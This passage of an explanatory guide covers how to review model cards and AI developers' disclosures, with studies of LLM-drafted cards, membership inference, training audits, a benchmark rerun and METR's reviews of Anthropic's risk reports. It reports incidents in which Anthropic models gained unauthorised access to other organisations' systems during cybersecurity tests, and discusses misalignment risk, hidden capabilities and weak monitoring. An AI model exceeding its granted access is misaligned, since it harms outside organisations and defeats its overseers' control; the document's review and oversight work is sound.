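Different people often write a card's entries months apart, so the entries can contradict each other even if each one seemed right to the person who wrote it. Someone who did not write the card should check it as a whole before the developer publishes it.

### A procedure for reviewers

The reviewer first splits the card into single claims. "We exported 45,000 staff letters, then dropped 3,100 about legal disputes and 1,900 near-copies" contains three claims. Software can do most of this splitting. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* used a small language model to split 48 Hugging Face cards into claims, with a median of 69 per card. Correcting the lists by hand changed only about 3% of the text on average.

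Next, the reviewer looks for a record that supports each claim, such as a script, a log, a spreadsheet of grades or a saved licence, and recalculates any figure from it. If the only source is another developer's card, the text should name it. If there is no source, the entry should read "unknown". Checking 69 claims at five minutes each takes just under six hours.

Gathering the records can also expose gaps in an earlier search. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator in August noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then scanned about 481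 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Finally, the reviewer compares the parts of the card with each other.

| Compare | Faults to look for |
|---|---|
| Intended uses and evaluation | A supported use that nobody tested, or test cases from an excluded use |
| Intended uses and training data | A language or type of input that the data lacks |
| Evaluation and training data | Test questions older than the newest training data |
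| Evaluation and limitations | A failure in the results that the limitations leave out |
| Version record and everything else | Figures from an earlier version without a label |

### Two faults in the housing team's card

Most of the housing team's claims pass. The letter counts add up, and the test letters are newer than the training data. But two of the comparisons reveal faults.

In use, the model receives a tenant's letter and the case notes, but the training data entry mentions neither. The entry lists 40,000 staff letters totalling 12 million tokens, an average of 300 tokens each, which is about the length of a reply alone. If the training script confirms that the team trained the model on replies without the tenants' letters or the case notes, the team should add this to the entry. The team can also list the missing notes as a suspected cause of the model's most serious error, because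 many of the replies promised repair dates that came from those notes.

The other fault is that the test probably included letters about legal disputes, which the card advises against using the model for. The team drew its 200 test letters at random from all the English letters it received in May. Legal disputes accounted for 3,100 of the 45,000 exported staff letters, or 7%, so about 14 of the test letters probably concerned one. Suppose the team rereads the test letters and finds 12 such letters, for which five drafts were acceptable. The result for the supported use is then 151 of 188, or 80% (95% interval 74% to 85%), instead of 78%. The team should publish both figures, since readers may be suspicious of a developer who drops cases after seeing the grades.

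A count of completed sections would miss both faults, and so would the 242-metric assessment of EU summaries, which covers only training data.

### What language models can draft

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested two tools based on Google's Gemini models. One rearranges an existing model card to fit a standard template, and the other writes a new card from the model's files and its research paper, if there is one. All 48 models in the study were popular and had long cards, so the tools may do worse on typical models.

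The rearranging tool kept a median of 93.8% of the claims in a card, but only 47.9% in the worst case. It also added unsupported material to about a tenth of the sections, despite instructions to add nothing. Additions were most common in the sections on intended users and ethical considerations, each affected in 15 of the 48 cards. The tool would list "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" when the original card named only some of these groups, or none. A developer who published that list would appear to support users it had never considered.

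The other tool was instructed to write "Insufficient information" if the files did not cover a section. The table shows how often sections were empty in the original cards, in drafts based on all the files, and in drafts based on all the files except the paper.

| Section | Original cards (48) | Drafts from all files (48) | Drafts without the paper (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
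| Out-of-scope uses | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Training datasets | 6% | 35% | 65% |
| Preparation of training data | 42% | 15% | 15% |
| Evaluation datasets | 23% | 35% | 88% |
| Main results | 29% | 42% | 88% |
| Caveats | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The last two columns are not directly comparable, because only 26 of the models had a paper to remove. The comparison probably understates how much the paper matters. If the evaluation datasets section were empty in 88% of the drafts for the 22 models that never had a paper, that would be about 19 empty sections, more than the 17 found in all 48 drafts.

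The tool described the preparation of the training data better than the original developers did, but it was worse at naming the datasets and stating caveats. It always filled in the intended uses, even without the paper. The remaining files mostly contain technical settings, not the developer's intentions, so the tool probably inferred the uses from the type of model.

A jury of language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 drafts and one to three incorrect sections in each of the other 22. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited file, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were unsupported inferences. These figures are rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the drafts and was also part of the jury, and the researchers did not confirm the jury's verdicts by hand. Some of the mismatches were useful because they revealed inconsistencies in the developers' own files. For example,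 BLOOM's vocabulary has 250,880 entries according to its configuration file and 250,680 according to its paper.

A larger test found similar omissions. For *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models write cards for 2,541 models and datasets using only the research papers, then compared these cards with reference cards. On average, the models filled more than 70% of the expected fields for basic details and performance, but less than half for ethical considerations. The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.55 out of 5 for the quality of its model cards but left out 21% of the fields. GPT-5 Mini scored 4.28 but left out 78%. A reader who judged only the text on the page would rate both models' cards highly and could miss how much GPT-5 Mini left out.

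Zhang and colleagues also gave the best model each project's code repository and Hugging Face page. Two human annotators rated the new cards almost the same as the old ones. The researchers conclude that the model leaves fields empty because it struggles to find scattered details, not because it lacks sources. This conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because they compared quality ratings rather than the number of fields filled.

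The reference cards are machine-made too. Three small models drafted each card and a larger one merged the drafts. The two annotators rated a sample of the merged cards about 4.1 out of 5 on average, with only moderate agreement. The winning model had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage.

Both studies used models from 2025. Current models probably omit less, but no drafter can supply a fact that nobody recorded. The housing team could let a model draft the technical details and tables, provided the model cites a file for every claim. The team should write the intended uses, exclusions and limitations itself, since these depend on its own decisions and on what its officers have seen.

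### A disclosure that may be machine-written

Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that a language model wrote the document Anthropic published to comply with California's AB 2013. The layout resembles documents that Claude produces, the PDF's title begins with "[DRAFT]", and the detector Pangram classified the whole text as AI-generated.

Pangram's maker claims that the detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, and Johnston concludes that a flagged document has a 99.99% chance of being machine-written. As with the image classifier's flags, that chance also depends on how common machine-written documents are, but the correction is small here. If only 1% of the documents checked were machine-written and Pangram caught 70% of those, a flagged document would still have a 98.6% chance of being machine-written. It is less clear whether the claimed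 error rate holds for formulaic legal text.

If the content were accurate and specific, its authorship would matter little. Johnston's more serious complaints are about the content:

- The disclosure gives the size of the data as "billions of tokens". Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion.
- It refers readers to each model's card for the period of data collection, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model, did not give one.
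- It states that the data "may include" aggregate consumer information to the extent that the sources contain it, which is true of any dataset.
- It does not mention the books that Anthropic scanned, unless they count as data from commercial suppliers.

A reviewer who followed the reference to the Opus 4.7 card would have found the second fault in minutes. But machine drafting cannot be the main reason for the disclosures' vagueness, because Johnston finds the OpenAI and xAI disclosures similarly vague and thinks that people wrote them. Anthropic's is also the longest of the three and in many respects the most detailed.

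Machine drafting removes a safeguard, because someone who writes a disclosure by hand usually has to ask colleagues which datasets they used, whereas a model can produce plausible text without anyone asking. When Johnston asked Claude for a deliberately vague disclosure for an imaginary laboratory, some phrases were nearly identical to those in Anthropic's. A developer who uses a model could add a line such as "A language model drafted this document. Two of our staff checked every claim against our records on 3 December 2026." Readers would know that someone had checked the document and whom to ask about it.

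### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check some parts of a card much better than others.

| Part | What outsiders can check | What they need the developer for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether named public sources exist, and sometimes whether a text was included | The full list of sources and the training mixture |
| Evaluation | Scores on public benchmarks | Scores on private tests |
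| Intended use | Whether the tests and licence match the stated uses | What the developer designed the model for |
| Limitations | Whether a stated failure occurs, and whether there are others | Failure rates in real use |

The best-known method for checking training data is membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the training set. It usually relies on models predicting text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they were not. Researchers often measure accuracy as the chance that the test scores a text from the training set higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In 2024 Duan and colleagues tried several methods on models trained on the Pile, where they knew which texts were in the training set, and most barely beat guesswork. In 2025 Hayes and colleagues used a method that takes much more computation, because it involves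 training many comparison models, and still scored below 0.7 in realistic settings.

A score of 0.7 is too low to settle a dispute about one article. If the scores for used and unused texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unused texts would detect only about 6% of used ones. The test would be more informative for a journalist with 200 articles. On average, it would flag about two if the developer had used none of them and about 11 if it had used them all.

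But to confirm that the false-alarm rate is 1%, the journalist needs similar articles that the developer certainly did not use. Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and others argued in 2024 that such a comparison set rarely exists. One remedy they discuss is to plant random text in advance. A writer could choose one of 1,000 random strings by lot and put it on a web page. A later model that was not trained on that page would have a one in 1,000 chance of predicting that string better than the other 999. This doesn't help with work that is already online, and a developer's filters might remove the string.

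Open training data makes the task much easier. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in an Olmo model's reply that also appear word for word in the model's training data, and shows the documents that contain them within seconds. A match proves that the passage was in the data, but not that the model's reply came from that document.

Developers who keep their data private could still prove their claims to an auditor. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that a developer give the auditor the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor would repeat short stretches of the training to check that each copy leads to the next, and test whether each copy is unusually good at predicting the data it was most recently trained on. In experiments, the method caught many kinds of false claim, but it could miss a small amount of undisclosed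 data. The auditor has to see all the material, so the public would still have to trust the auditor.

The housing team's case is simpler because its fine-tuning run was small. An auditor with permission to see the letters could repeat the run in a few hours on one modern chip. The team could publish a hash of the training file now, so the auditor could later confirm nobody had changed it.

### When an independent rerun disagrees

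In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. After the public release in April 2025, Epoch AI ran the test itself and got about 10%. Epoch used 290 problems, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 14%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

Both scores may have been correct. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better harness, and OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems. OpenAI also released a different version of o3 from the one it had tested in December. The 10% score was more useful to customers because it described the model they could buy.

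Outsiders cannot rerun the housing team's test, because the letters are private. They can recalculate the results and intervals from the spreadsheet of grades, which would reveal an arithmetic mistake but not lenient grading by an officer. Another landlord could also test the model on 50 of its own letters. A lower score would not refute the 78%, since the letters and policies would differ, but it would matter more to that landlord than the 78% does.

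### Reviews of risk claims

Developers of the most capable models also publish arguments that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low and divided its argument into eight numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. A reviewer can accept some claims and reject others.

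METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

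If the agreement that the risk is low rests on the models being unable to do enough harm, a more capable model requires a new assessment. The reviewers' doubt about the methods also suggests a useful test for ordinary cards, which is to ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. If 5% of the housing team's drafts threatened eviction, a sample of 300 would almost certainly have included one. At a rate of one in 10,000, the sample would probably have included none, so it can't rule out that rate.

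Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who had read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

Outside reviews also differ in how independent they are. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, most of the evidence came from Anthropic. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were starting to receive access similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more private information as a result, but readers could see little of it.

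| METR's publication | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, plus a few tests by METR | Could review and edit it |
| October: misalignment | Anthropic's internal report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| November: AI research | Extensive private data | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

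In November METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the August report, agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Reviews can improve a document as well as assess it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. A developer who cites a review should report what the reviewers thought of both the evidence and the conclusion. For example, writing only that METR agreed in its October review that the risk was low would be accurate but would omit the review's main criticism.
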